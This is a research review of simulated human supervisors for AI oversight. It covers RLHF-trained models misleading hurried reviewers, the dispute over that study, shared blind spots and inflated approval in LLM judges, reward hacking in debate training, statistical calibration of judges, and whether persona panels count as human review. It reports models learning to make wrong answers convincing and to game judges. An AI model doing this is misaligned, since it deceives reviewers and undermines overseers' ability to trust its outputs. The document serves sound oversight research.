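After the model was trained, reviewers accepted 47.9% of its wrong programs, up from 29.6%, even though they spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Some of the wrong programs passed every test the reviewers wrote, although training had never used those tests. So training a model to please a rough simulation of the reviewers also made the reviewers themselves more likely to accept its wrong programs. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the wrong outputs misled reviewers far less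 often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?*, have since challenged how much the study says about normal training. (Carroll also co-led the study with simulated users, so this isn't scepticism about the general risk.) They examined the code and found two serious problems in the question-answering half:

- The reward model never saw the story that the questions were about, so it could judge only how convincing an argument sounded.
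- The code cut the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, this left the model in training without enough information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions.

A model in that position can learn to give convincing answers but has no way to learn which answers are correct. The critics reran one of the two question-answering experiments with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. They then put the missing-story problems back but kept the newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it didn't fall as the reward rose, which it had done when they reran the original set-up. The original pattern therefore depended partly on the older model or the lack of reasoning.

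The programming half had similar but milder flaws. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and the limit on program length may have encouraged dense programs that were harder to review. The critics would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect, but they didn't rerun that experiment.

Wen and colleagues defend their set-up in a reply included in another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* They say that cutting off long inputs is common outside the largest companies, and that they deliberately hid the story from the reward model because people in a hurry can't check a long text either.

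The finding that people accepted more wrong answers still stands. The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF would produce a model that misleads people this much, because training made the model more accurate when it could find the right answer. Nobody has repeated the study's human evaluation with the corrected set-up, so the improved model's remaining wrong answers, 28% of the total, may also be more convincing than before.

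The dispute matters for simulated supervisors because researchers often weaken a judge by hiding a text from it. This is fairly safe in a debate where the judge sees verified quotations and an opposing argument. Training a model against a judge that has neither the text nor this help is much riskier, particularly when the model can't work out the right answer either.

### Shared errors

In most of Williams and colleagues' settings, the chatbot and its simulated users were copies of the same model. This is convenient, but a supervisor that resembles the model being trained may overlook the same faults that model does. The two can share many misconceptions, because they may have learned from much of the same text or one may have been trained on the other's output.

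Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this effect on primary-school maths problems. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered without step-by-step reasoning, judged its own answers without an answer key, and trained on its own verdicts. The share of its answers that it approved rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. In a control experiment that trained on the answer key instead, approval didn't become inflated and accuracy rose by about three points, so the problem came from the judge, not the training method.

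The gap between approval and accuracy follows a simple formula. If a is the share of answers that are right, f is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and m is the share of right answers it rejects, then

approval − accuracy = (1 − a)f − am

The gap cannot exceed 1 − a, because that is the share of answers that are wrong. In a test where the model could reason step by step and started at 84% accuracy, the gap was only nine points. The danger is greatest on tasks the model usually gets wrong, which are also the tasks where good supervision would be most useful.

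Zhou then gave the same answers to judges that had played no part in the training. They became more lenient too:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all accepting | 43.8% | 55.2% |

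Acceptance rose by 20 points or more for the Qwen judges and by 9 to 15 points for the others, which suggests that some blind spots are specific to the Qwen family and others are more general. Gemma had less room to rise because it started so high. The table shows one run. On average over three runs, the panel of three families accepted 65% of wrong answers after training.

The correlations between pairs of judges' errors were 0.29 to 0.38. Before training, the three judges unanimously accepted 44% of the wrong answers, compared with about 24% if their errors had been independent. After training, they unanimously accepted 55%, and would have accepted 47% even with independent errors, because training against one judge had made all three more likely to accept wrong answers.

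These were small models answering without reasoning, which kept their accuracy low, and stronger judges would catch most mistakes in primary-school maths. But the problem also appeared in programming, without any training against the judge. When the even smaller Qwen3-1.7B wrote programs with normal reasoning and judged them itself, it approved about 58% of them, but only 30% worked.

Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before using the one under review cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false approvals can't exceed its own error rate. This judge could solve about 93% of the problems. The method offers much less protection when the supervisor can't do the task, and a simulator that solves every problem first is no longer much like a hurried human reviewer.

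### Do judges prefer their own model's answers?

Self-preference is a related bias in which a judge rates its own model's answers higher than equally good answers from other models. GPT-5.6-Sol showed signs of it when marking factual answers, as did AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators.

Shared errors can look like self-preference. If a judge has learned the same false claim as the model that wrote an answer, it will mark that answer as right even if it doesn't favor familiar writing. A high acceptance rate isn't enough to show self-preference either. Before training in Zhou's experiment, Gemma accepted more of Qwen's wrong answers than Qwen itself did. Testing for self-preference properly requires answers of known quality from several models, with each model judging all of them.

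Self-preference is a serious problem when comparing two models, because it can change which one wins. In training, an equal bonus for every answer would do no harm, but the judge may favour certain habits of its own, such as particular phrases or ways of organising an answer. Training would then make the model write more and more like its judge, and the rising score would look like an improvement.

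### Adding a critic during training

A critic might prevent some of this by pointing out faults that the judge would miss. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tested this idea on competition-style maths problems. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting errors in the scoring. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash learned to solve the problems, while a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its answers and was not trained. In the debate version, the model in training also played the critic, and in that role it earned more reward the more often the judge rejected an answer.

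| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the answer key. It raised peak accuracy only slightly, but the difference grew as training continued. Accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic, but with the judge alone it fell even as the reward kept rising. This is useful because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

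In one of the paper's side experiments, reward hacking developed faster when the judge chose the better of two answers than when it saw one answer at a time. Most simulated preference labels come from such comparisons. In another experiment, the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, and the ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical ability did. They think this is because a judge tends to make the same kinds of error on many problems, while mathematical skills are more specific.

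The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. The researchers think that without some such restriction, models trained through debate will normally end up exploiting the judge. They tested only maths, and both the judge and the model were versions of Gemini.

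In *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B on easier maths problems, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The model's solutions became more accurate, and improved more than when it trained without a critic. But in the version with the longest debates, the judge became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The same thing happened more slowly with a stronger judge.

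A model can improve while its judge gets worse, because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem, and what matters is which attempts score better than the others. If the judge accepted 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, it would reject most of the good work, but correct solutions would still be accepted more often than wrong ones. The same verdicts would be almost useless for finding out how many solutions were right. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge is still accurate because the model is improving, or that the model is failing because the judge rejects its work.

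Wells and colleagues blame the rules of their debates, which gave the critic the last word and rewarded it for every rejection, even when its criticism was unfair. They show results from a single random seed and say they put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the comparison method.

It is unclear whether the critic also has to learn. In Gould and colleagues' experiments, adding an ordinary critic stopped stronger selection from lowering accuracy on programming problems, and selecting the most effective critiques didn't measurably improve on that. In the Gemini study, preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs without one. The results may differ because selection only chooses among existing answers, while training can produce new answers whose flaws a fixed critic misses.

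### More judges, fresh judges or people?

People often suggest using a panel of different models. Dung and Mai illustrate why independence matters for any set of safeguards. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail at once in one of every ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but in 10% of cases if they always fail together.

Suppose the developer in the selection example averages the scores of three simulated supervisors, each with an error variance of 0.5, and again keeps the best of 100 answers. If the supervisors' errors are independent, the error in the winning score falls from 1.02 with one supervisor to 0.39 with three. If the errors have a correlation of 0.35, roughly what Zhou measured between judges, it falls only to 0.63. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of supervisors would leave an error of 0.40, about the same as three independent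 ones.

The example also assumes that the errors stay the same during training, and Zhou's results suggest that they don't. Training directly against the panel of three families didn't solve the problem either. In Carro and colleagues' debate experiments, panels of model judges brought no significant gain in accuracy, even though no model was trained against them. When copies of one model discussed a debate, minority judges gave in to the majority more often when they were right than when they were wrong, even though those who were right had been more confident. In panels that mixed models and personas, the pattern reversed. Carro and colleagues say that how to prevent the exploitation of judges is an open problem.

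Another option is to refresh the supervisor during training, as Ye and Benton did with new feedback from their expert. In the selection example, a new supervisor with independent errors would give the winner an average score of 2.05 instead of 3.07, which would expose the error. If its errors had a correlation of 0.35 with the old supervisor's, the average would be 2.41, and about a third of the error would stay hidden. A new version of the same model is likely to share even more of the old one's errors, so refreshing helps more when the new feedback comes from a different source.

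The Gemini researchers think debate is more likely than repeated updates to keep working as models improve, because the critic improves along with the model. That is plausible, but they didn't compare the two, and a developer could use both.

People are the most obvious different source, and periodic human checks can reveal problems that a panel of models has missed. It makes sense to keep at least some of these checks out of training, as Zhou did with the answer key, because a model trained on them could learn to pass them too. The checks also have to be better than the judgements they test. Wen and colleagues' hurried reviewers accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers, so a quick human check might only have confirmed the inflated score.

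The choice of which outputs people check also matters. If 2% of users are vulnerable, as in the simulated-user experiment, a random sample needs 149 conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least one vulnerable user. Williams and colleagues recommend looking closely at suspicious conversations from the training data, where behaviour that targets vulnerable users is more likely to show up than in general tests.

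## How can a few human judgements correct many simulated ones?

If people rate a random sample of the outputs that a simulated supervisor has rated, a researcher can measure how far off the simulator is on average and subtract that error from its ratings. This works even if the simulator imitates people poorly, although a better imitation makes the result more precise.

### Why a realistic simulator still needs correcting

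*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of using simulated people to draw conclusions about real ones. In heuristic validation, a researcher shows that the simulation matches human results in one setting, perhaps after improving the prompt or fine-tuning the model, and then uses it in place of human participants in similar settings. In statistical calibration, the researcher also collects some human data in the study and uses it to correct the simulated results.

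Heuristic validation is good enough for exploration. Someone could simulate 20 versions of a warning label and try the best three on people, and a bad guess would only waste some effort. Bad guesses may be common, though. Hullman and colleagues cite Cui, Li and Zhou (2025), who used language models to repeat 156 published experiments. The models' responses showed significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people's responses had shown none.

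Researchers need statistical calibration to draw firm conclusions from a model's ratings, because ratings that match people's in one setting may not match them in the next. This problem remains even after a careful check like the alternative annotator test if the researcher then relies on the model's ratings alone.

Even a judge with high agreement can rank systems wrongly, because its few errors can all favour the same system. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge agrees with the truth at a rate r, its average score for a system can be off by up to 1 − r in either direction. Agreement alone therefore can't guarantee the right order for two systems unless they differ by more than 2(1 − r). Many competing models differ by only a few points, so guaranteeing their order would require agreement of about 99%.

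### The basic correction

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced the best-known method of calibration. To estimate how often people would approve a system's outputs, it works like this:

1. The simulator rates a large number of outputs, N, and the researcher averages the ratings.
2. The researcher draws a separate random sample of n outputs from the same source, and both people and the simulator rate them.
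3. For each output in the sample, the researcher subtracts the simulated rating from the human one, then averages the differences.
4. The researcher adds this average difference to the average from step 1.

In symbols,

estimate = mean simulated rating on N outputs + mean (human − simulated) on n outputs

Suppose each rating is 1 for "approve" or 0 for "reject", and 10,000 simulated ratings average 0.78. On another 400 outputs, human ratings average 0.66 and simulated ratings average 0.77. The simulated average is 0.11 too high on those outputs, so the corrected estimate of the average human rating is 0.78 − 0.11 = 0.67.

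The simulator's bias appears in both parts of the formula and cancels out, so the method has no systematic error even if the simulator is useless. A simulator that approved everything would average 1 on both sets of outputs, and the estimate would be 1 + (0.66 − 1) = 0.66, the human average.

The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from sample to sample, is

√( variance of (human − simulated) / n + variance of simulated / N )

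With a correlation of 0.5 between human and simulated ratings, the standard error of the combined estimate is about 0.0229. The 400 human ratings alone would have a standard error of 0.0237, so adding the 10,000 simulated ratings barely improves precision. The simulated ratings alone would have a standard error of about 0.004, but they would give an uncorrected estimate of 0.78.

### Giving the simulator less weight

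The basic correction gains so little here because it replaces the human rating, which is noisy, with the difference between the human and simulated ratings, which are both noisy. In this example, it would be worse than ignoring the simulator if the correlation were below about 0.46.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by adding a weight, λ:

estimate = human mean + λ × (simulated mean on N outputs − simulated mean on n outputs)

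When λ is 1, this is the basic correction, and when λ is 0, it ignores the simulator. Written this way, the formula also has an intuitive explanation. The simulator rated the 400 outputs slightly lower than the 10,000, which suggests that the 400 happened to be slightly worse than usual. The human average should therefore go up a little, and λ determines how much. The best value is

λ = covariance of human and simulated / ((1 + n/N) × variance of simulated)

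Here it is about 0.54, which gives an estimate of 0.66 + 0.54 × 0.01, or about 0.665.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Equivalent number of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.660 | 0.0237 | 400 |
| Basic correction | 0.670 | 0.0229 | about 430 |
| Tuned weight | 0.665 | 0.0206 | about 527 |

The tuned estimate is never less precise than the human ratings alone when the sample is large. This isn't guaranteed in small samples, because the researcher has to estimate λ from few ratings.

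### Why is the saving usually small?

The tuned weight is closely related to control variates, an older technique for making computer simulations more precise. It also shows how many human labels a simulator can save. Let H be a human rating, S the simulated rating of the same output and μ the simulator's average over all outputs. The adjusted rating

H − λ(S − μ)

has the same average as H, because S − μ averages zero. Its variance is

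Var(H) − 2λ Cov(H, S) + λ² Var(S)

The variance of the adjusted ratings is lowest when λ = Cov(H, S) / Var(S). It then equals (1 − ρ²) Var(H), where ρ is the correlation between the human ratings H and the simulated ratings S. The standard error depends on the variance divided by the number of human ratings, so (1 − ρ²)n adjusted ratings are as precise as n ordinary ones, which reduces the number of human ratings needed by a fraction ρ².

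A correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces the number of human ratings needed by 25%, and a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by only 9%. These reductions are upper limits because the calculation treats μ as known exactly, which would take an unlimited number of simulated ratings. With 10,000 simulated ratings and a correlation of 0.5, matching the precision of 400 human ratings alone takes about 303 human ratings instead of 300.

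*Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) measured the saving on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two chatbots. GPT-4 and a much smaller reward model each saved an average of 12.2% of human labels. Another small reward model, Skywork-8B, saved 8.3% as released and 24.8% after fine-tuning on human votes. Those votes never involved the chatbot under test, so the improvement carried over to a chatbot the reward model hadn't seen. On MT-Bench, the best saving was only 12.6%. In repeated small samples of votes, the actual savings closely matched ρ².

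Those savings correspond to correlations of about 0.35 for GPT-4 and 0.5 for the fine-tuned model. Newer judges may do better, but human disagreement limits the saving. It can't exceed the correlation between two people's independent ratings of the same output, because a simulator can't predict the part of a rating that varies from person to person. In AlpacaFarm, people choosing between two answers agreed about 66% of the time. If each answer is equally likely to win, that is a correlation of about 0.32, so even a perfect simulator would save only about a third.

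This also means that a less lifelike simulator can work better here. Randomly flipping a quarter of the verdicts, as AlpacaFarm did, halves the correlation with human choices, which cuts the saving to a quarter of what it was. It is better to average several runs of the simulator on each output, or to have it give a probability.

Results for simulated participants in behavioural studies are similar. Hullman and colleagues cite Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), who added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The simulated decisions were worth at most 1,275 extra human decisions, a gain of about 13%. Krsteski and colleagues (2025) gained up to 14% on two large surveys. Hullman and colleagues warn that by the time a researcher has enough human data to measure the simulator's bias reliably, that data may be enough by itself.

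The limit is particularly important for overseeing AI systems stronger than the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge's right-or-wrong verdicts are correct no more often than the evaluated model's answers, ρ² can't exceed one half. No unbiased correction can then reduce the number of labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge gives. In their experiments, larger reductions were rare and appeared only when some of the best models of the time judged much weaker ones.

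### How many human reviews should one keep?

Researchers often use human ratings only to check an LLM judge, then report the judge's ratings alone. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) recommends two-stage sampling instead. The model rates every output, people rate a random subset, and both sets of ratings go into the final estimate. The researcher sets each output's probability of human review and so knows it exactly.

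Suppose a study would need n* human reviews without a simulator. If the simulator rates N outputs, Kim's variance formula gives the number of human reviews still needed as

n = N(1 − ρ²) / (N/n* − ρ²)

In Kim's example, n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7. With 2,000 simulated ratings, 65 human reviews are enough. A researcher who can collect 100 human reviews needs only 400 simulated ratings. But a ρ² of 0.7 means a correlation of 0.84, far higher than in the Chatbot Arena results. With a correlation of 0.5, the same 2,000 simulated ratings would reduce the number of human reviews needed only from 200 to 154.

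Extra simulated ratings soon add little. As the number of simulated ratings, N, grows, the number of human reviews needed, n, approaches n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 in Kim's example. For a study that would otherwise need 100 human reviews, doubling the simulated ratings from 200 to 400 lowers that number from 33 to 25 if ρ² is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 if ρ² is 0.1.

Simulators are also better at predicting some kinds of rating than others. Kim cites Kumar and colleagues (2026), who compared a model with experts on 21 aspects of empathic communication and found kappas from 0.17 to 0.86. It makes sense to spend more human reviews where the simulator predicts poorly. In another of Kim's examples, there are 500 outputs of each of two kinds, with a ρ² of 0.8 for one and 0.3 for the other:

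| Human reviews, easily predicted kind | Human reviews, other kind | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 61 | 94 |
| 150 | 45 | 195 |

Both plans are as precise as 200 human reviews without a simulator. The second plan is deliberately poor, though. By Kim's formula, sampling both kinds equally would take about 101 reviews. Across the cases Kim examined, targeting the reviews saved at most 12.9% compared with equal sampling, and barely 2% when ρ² was 0.6 for one kind and 0.3 for the other. So equal sampling is reasonable unless the simulator is much better at one kind than the other.

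A researcher who picks some kinds of items for human review more often than others has to weight each human rating by one divided by that item's chance of selection. Otherwise, the kinds picked more often would count too much.

### What if the raters aren't a random sample?

These corrections assume that people rate a random sample of the outputs that matter, and that the raters are like the people whose opinion matters. Often neither is true. Crowdworkers may skip disturbing conversations, and they may be younger than a chatbot's users.

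Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a correction for both problems that uses ratings from persona prompts. First, they train a statistical model to predict human ratings from the text, the rater's characteristics and the persona's rating. Then they estimate

mean predicted rating for the target group + weighted mean of (human − predicted) for the actual raters

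The weights are larger for kinds of people and outputs that are more common in the target group than among the completed ratings.

Suppose half of a chatbot's users are under 50 and approve 80% of its answers, while the rest approve 50%. The true average is 65%. If 80% of the raters are under 50, their average is 74%. A persona simulator approves 85% of answers whatever the user's age. The basic correction subtracts the 11-point gap between the simulator and the raters, which gives 74% instead of 65%.

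With correct weights, each age group counts for half, so the simulator's average error is half of 5 points plus half of 35, or 20 points. Subtracting this from 85% gives the correct 65%. The estimate is also right if the statistical model has learned the correct rate for each age group. Its average prediction for the chatbot's users is then already 65%, and its errors average zero within each group, so bad weights do no harm. Statisticians call the method doubly robust because it works if either the predictions or the weights are good enough.

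Guerdan and colleagues tested how often various methods' 95% confidence intervals contained the true average, which should be 95% of the time. They used synthetic data and two collections of chatbot conversations, PRISM and DICES. They varied the mismatch between raters and target, the number of missing ratings and the quality of the personas.

| Method | Invented data | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
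| Persona ratings alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tuned weight (PPI++) | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| More flexible correction (RePPI) | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust | 100% | 93% | 86% |

The tuned weight almost always gave a wrong answer here, although it never does harm with a large random sample. The doubly robust method did much better but still fell short on DICES, the only one of the three with real human ratings. GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings on PRISM, so that test shows that the statistics work but not that the personas resemble people. Most of the persona ratings in the DICES tests were human ratings with added errors, although the researchers also tried actual persona prompts. GPT-5's ratings correlated with people's at 0.43 and GPT-4o mini's at 0.23, and the intervals were more reliable with GPT-5.

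The method also assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same output the same way, whichever group they came from. A paid rater and a worried patient could both be 60-year-old women and still react very differently to a chatbot's medical advice, and weighting by age and sex would not correct for that difference.

### New outputs, new models and bad labels

Collecting human ratings for every study is expensive. One alternative is to learn a simulator's errors from past studies and apply the same correction to a new one. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) tested this with headlines from the website Upworthy, which had randomly shown visitors different headlines for the same article. In 417 of these experiments, a headline with a question was compared to one without. GPT-4o mini predicted how often people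 would click on each headline.

Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, a summary of the work, reports that the uncorrected predictions recovered only 39% of the effect on real visitors. The researchers then learned a correction from some of the experiments and tested it on others. A linear correction missed the human result by 3.8 standard errors, while more flexible machine-learning methods came close enough that the remaining difference could be explained by chance.

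A correction borrowed from past experiments is valid only if the simulator's prediction captures everything about the change that affects people, and the relationship between predictions and human behaviour is the same as before. Researchers can partly check these conditions on old experiments but not on a new kind of change. Headlines are also an unusually easy case because the texts are short, the outcome is yes or no, and there are thousands of past experiments. A new form of debate or a new tool for catching errors has no comparable archive of experiments.

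Training can cause the same problem without anyone changing the task. Suppose the ratings in the first example were collected before training, and the researcher keeps using the correction of −0.11 afterwards. Training against the simulator raises the simulator's average rating to 0.90, while people still approve 66% of outputs. The old correction gives an estimate of 0.79, which wrongly suggests a large improvement. Only new human ratings of the trained model's outputs would reveal the error.

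A change to the simulator is easier to handle. If a provider updates the underlying model, the old correction may be wrong, but people's ratings of the old outputs are still usable. The researcher can have the new version rate all the same outputs and recalculate the correction. Using the old version's ratings for the 400 outputs and the new version's for the 10,000 would be a serious mistake, because the two biases would no longer cancel out. Spotify recommends collecting new human data as well, since people's behaviour may also have changed.

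No statistical correction can fix errors in the human ratings it relies on. In Wen and colleagues' study, hurried reviewers accepted 70.2% of one trained model's wrong answers. If an AI judge rejected all of those answers, correcting it with the reviewers' verdicts would raise its approval rate for them from 0% to about 70%. That would help someone predict how hurried reviewers behave, but it would mislead someone measuring whether the answers are true. Kim's method also treats human ratings as the gold standard. Hullman and colleagues warn that small human studies are often unreliable, and that a vague term like "helpfulness" may not give people or models a clear target.

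The correction also applies only to the average. If a simulator overrates long answers and underrates short ones, the average could be right while the simulator still picks the wrong answer from a pair. To improve individual ratings, a researcher can use the human data to predict the simulator's error on each output and subtract it. But this depends on accurate predictions, and a model trained on the adjusted ratings could learn to exploit the remaining errors.

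### A validation procedure

A researcher who wants to compare two versions of an oversight method, for example with and without a warning label, could proceed as follows:

1. **Define the target.** Decide whose judgement matters, under what conditions, and how small a difference would be worth detecting. "Approval by non-experts with three minutes per answer" is specific enough to test. If the aim is to measure whether answers are true, use an answer key or qualified experts instead.
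2. **Fix the simulator.** Settle on a model version, a prompt and a number of runs per output. Use separate human data to develop the prompt or fine-tune the model. As *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains, using the same ratings to train a predictor and to correct it makes the confidence intervals too narrow.
3. **Run a pilot.** Have people rate a random sample of outputs and calculate the correlation with the simulator. Use a cautious figure for planning, because small pilots are imprecise. With 100 outputs and a measured correlation of 0.5, the true correlation could easily be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.63, which means a saving of between 11% and 40%.
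4. **Calculate how many human ratings the study needs.** Suppose people approve about 66% of outputs and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. People alone would have to rate about 1,400 outputs per version. With a correlation of 0.5 and plenty of simulated ratings, this falls to about 1,050. Counting simulated ratings as human ones would make the study far too small, a mistake that *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns about. If the saving isn't worth the trouble, use people alone.
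5. **Sample at random from both versions.** Record each output's chance of selection, as well as which ratings are missing and why. If many are missing, or the raters differ from the target group, use a doubly robust estimate.
6. **Correct each version separately.** The simulator's bias may differ between them, partly because changing the prompt can also change the person the model simulates. Report the human, simulated and corrected results side by side, with confidence intervals for the human and corrected ones.
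7. **Look for errors hidden by the average.** Compare human and simulated ratings for each important kind of output and group of people. Where there are too few human ratings to tell, collect more or make no claim about that group.
8. **Repeat the human check when something changes.** New tasks, new groups of users and further training all call for new human ratings. After an update to the simulator alone, start by having it rate the old outputs again.

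## Does review by a simulated person count as human oversight?

Suppose a company builds an AI system that screens job applications. To decide whether to release it, the company sets up a panel of 12 simulated reviewers, prompted to act as recruiters, applicants and an employment lawyer. The panel reads 5,000 of the system's decisions overnight and votes 11 to 1 for release. The company then announces that its system has passed human review.

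Whether that is true depends on what human oversight is for. People who ask for it usually want some mixture of:

- information about what people want, such as whether applicants would accept rejection over a gap in their CV;
- a check that catches errors, such as the system turning down everyone with a foreign degree;
- the authority to refuse or stop, held by someone who has to answer for the decision.

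The panel can supply some of the information, as long as the company has compared the panel's votes with those of real recruiters and applicants. The panel can also catch errors, even if it doesn't judge as real people do. Spotting the problem with foreign degrees is useful whether or not a real recruiter would have spotted it.

A panel of simulated people, including a simulated lawyer, can vote on whether a company should release a system, but the vote has no effect until someone at the company acts on it. If the system turns out to discriminate, no court can question the simulated lawyer. The company could write software that blocks the release whenever the panel votes no, which would be a real safeguard, but the person who can switch that software off would still have authority over the release.

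### The case for yes

The best argument for simulated review starts from a perfect simulation. In *A human simulator is a minimal example of a capable, aligned AI*, Biddulph (2026) argues that an AI that matched a particular human's behavior as closely as possible would in some sense be "trivially aligned" to that human. Biddulph assumes that the AI could imitate the person on any mental task, faster and more cheaply than the person could do it, and in many copies at once. If the company would trust Maria, an experienced employment lawyer, to decide on the release, it is hard to see why the company shouldn't trust a simulation that reaches her verdict on every file.

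Maria would be exhausted by file 4,000, so a simulation that never tires isn't strictly faithful. The company could probably fix this by giving Maria a few randomly chosen files each morning and comparing the simulation's verdicts with hers.

An older essay, *Turing test passing AI implies aligned AI*, takes the idea further. It describes a machine copy of a person whose outputs no detector could statistically distinguish from the original's, over something like a year of life and in states such as sleepy or slightly tipsy. The detector may combine people and machines and use up to 10³⁵ computing operations. The essay proposes building a safe superintelligence as a large organisation staffed by such copies.

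Both arguments depend on a condition that current simulators are far from meeting. For example, a classifier correctly identified nearly all of Meshi and Goldman's simulated shoppers as simulated. Even a perfect copy of a person would have that person's faults, and Biddulph warns that powerful human simulators could still be very harmful and destabilising.

### How good are human reviewers?

A more practical argument for simulated review is that real reviewers aren't very good. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, hired 106 freelancers in the UK to check GPT-4's answers to 48 two-option questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. GPT-4, now long superseded, got 75% of them right, and participants knew that it was right most of the time but not always. Each question went like this:

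1. The participant estimated how likely each option was to be correct.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and revised the estimate. Half of the participants also got a list of AI-written suggestions for what to research.
3. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

Participants were right 74% of the time without the suggestions and 73% with them. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always agreed with GPT-4. If everyone used the full 20 minutes, they spent about 1,700 hours on research without improving on that score.

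Participants also grew more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing the research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports existing beliefs. One participant who had backed a wrong answer reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

That reasoning has some merit, but it justifies only a small increase in confidence. Suppose a non-expert's research exposes 30% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. If their confidence in an answer starts at 75%, finding no problem should raise it to 81%. The suggestions didn't make research much better at exposing wrong answers. Experts who looked at the questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to point a non-expert towards the right answer. Still, participants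 moved less towards GPT-4's wrong answers than towards its right ones.

In a smaller experiment, 192 people chatted with a model before answering. They scored 69%, or 73% if they first saw arguments for both options. The model alone scored 75%. The longer 2025 version of *Confirmation bias* adds that seeing both sides helped when the model was wrong, which fits the gains people made from debate in other studies.

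Recchia and colleagues reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching study, in which people with an AI assistant had outperformed both the assistant alone and unaided people. On the exam questions, participants averaged 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong, and they did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered what they knew and deferred to the assistant on the rest, a strategy that stops helping once the assistant knows everything the person knows. The difference in message counts may also just reflect harder questions leading to longer conversations.

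Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer present doesn't make oversight reliable, and that extended use of automated systems wears down the critical thinking overseers need. So a panel of real recruiters might have approved the hiring system as readily as the simulated panel did.

This is a good argument against relying on hurried non-experts, but it does little to support using simulated people. A faithful simulation of Recchia's participants would work faster but have the same confirmation bias. A simulation without the bias is really an AI judge, and the company can no longer claim that people would have reached the same verdict. An AI judge might also have the bias, since Recchia and colleagues cite several studies that found it in language models. Mitchell and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from weak human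 oversight. They argue that developers should design AI systems around what overseers need.

### The case for no

A simulated person's views don't reflect how real people have changed their minds since its training data was collected. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, point out that humans are by definition more accurate than AI about what humans prefer. They doubt that AI can work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them.

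Retraining the simulator or putting recent news in its prompt can update its information about events, but it still has to predict how people will react to them. In the earlier tests of digital twins, predicting whether someone would change their mind was particularly difficult. New situations also have no human verdicts to compare with the simulator's, so its fidelity is least certain in the cases where oversight matters most. Human reviewers are also untested on new cases, but they can ask questions, request more time and find out later whether they were right.

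Suppose the hiring system later rejects nearly every applicant over 50. A human recruiter who had approved the system would probably check applicants' ages next time. The simulated recruiter, with no memory of the first decision, would make the same judgement again. The company could add the incident to the prompt, but then the company would be choosing what the reviewer learns from it.

Control of the prompt is, to my mind's eye of a sceptical regulator, the most serious practical objection.

 

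Suppose the hiring system is bad enough that any one version of the panel has an 80% chance of rejecting it. If the company secretly tries ten versions, with different personas and instructions, it has an 89% chance of getting at least one approval if the verdicts are independent. An outside auditor could prevent this by fixing the prompt in advance and running the panel once. The company could also look for human reviewers who would approve the system, but the ones it dropped would know and could tell others.

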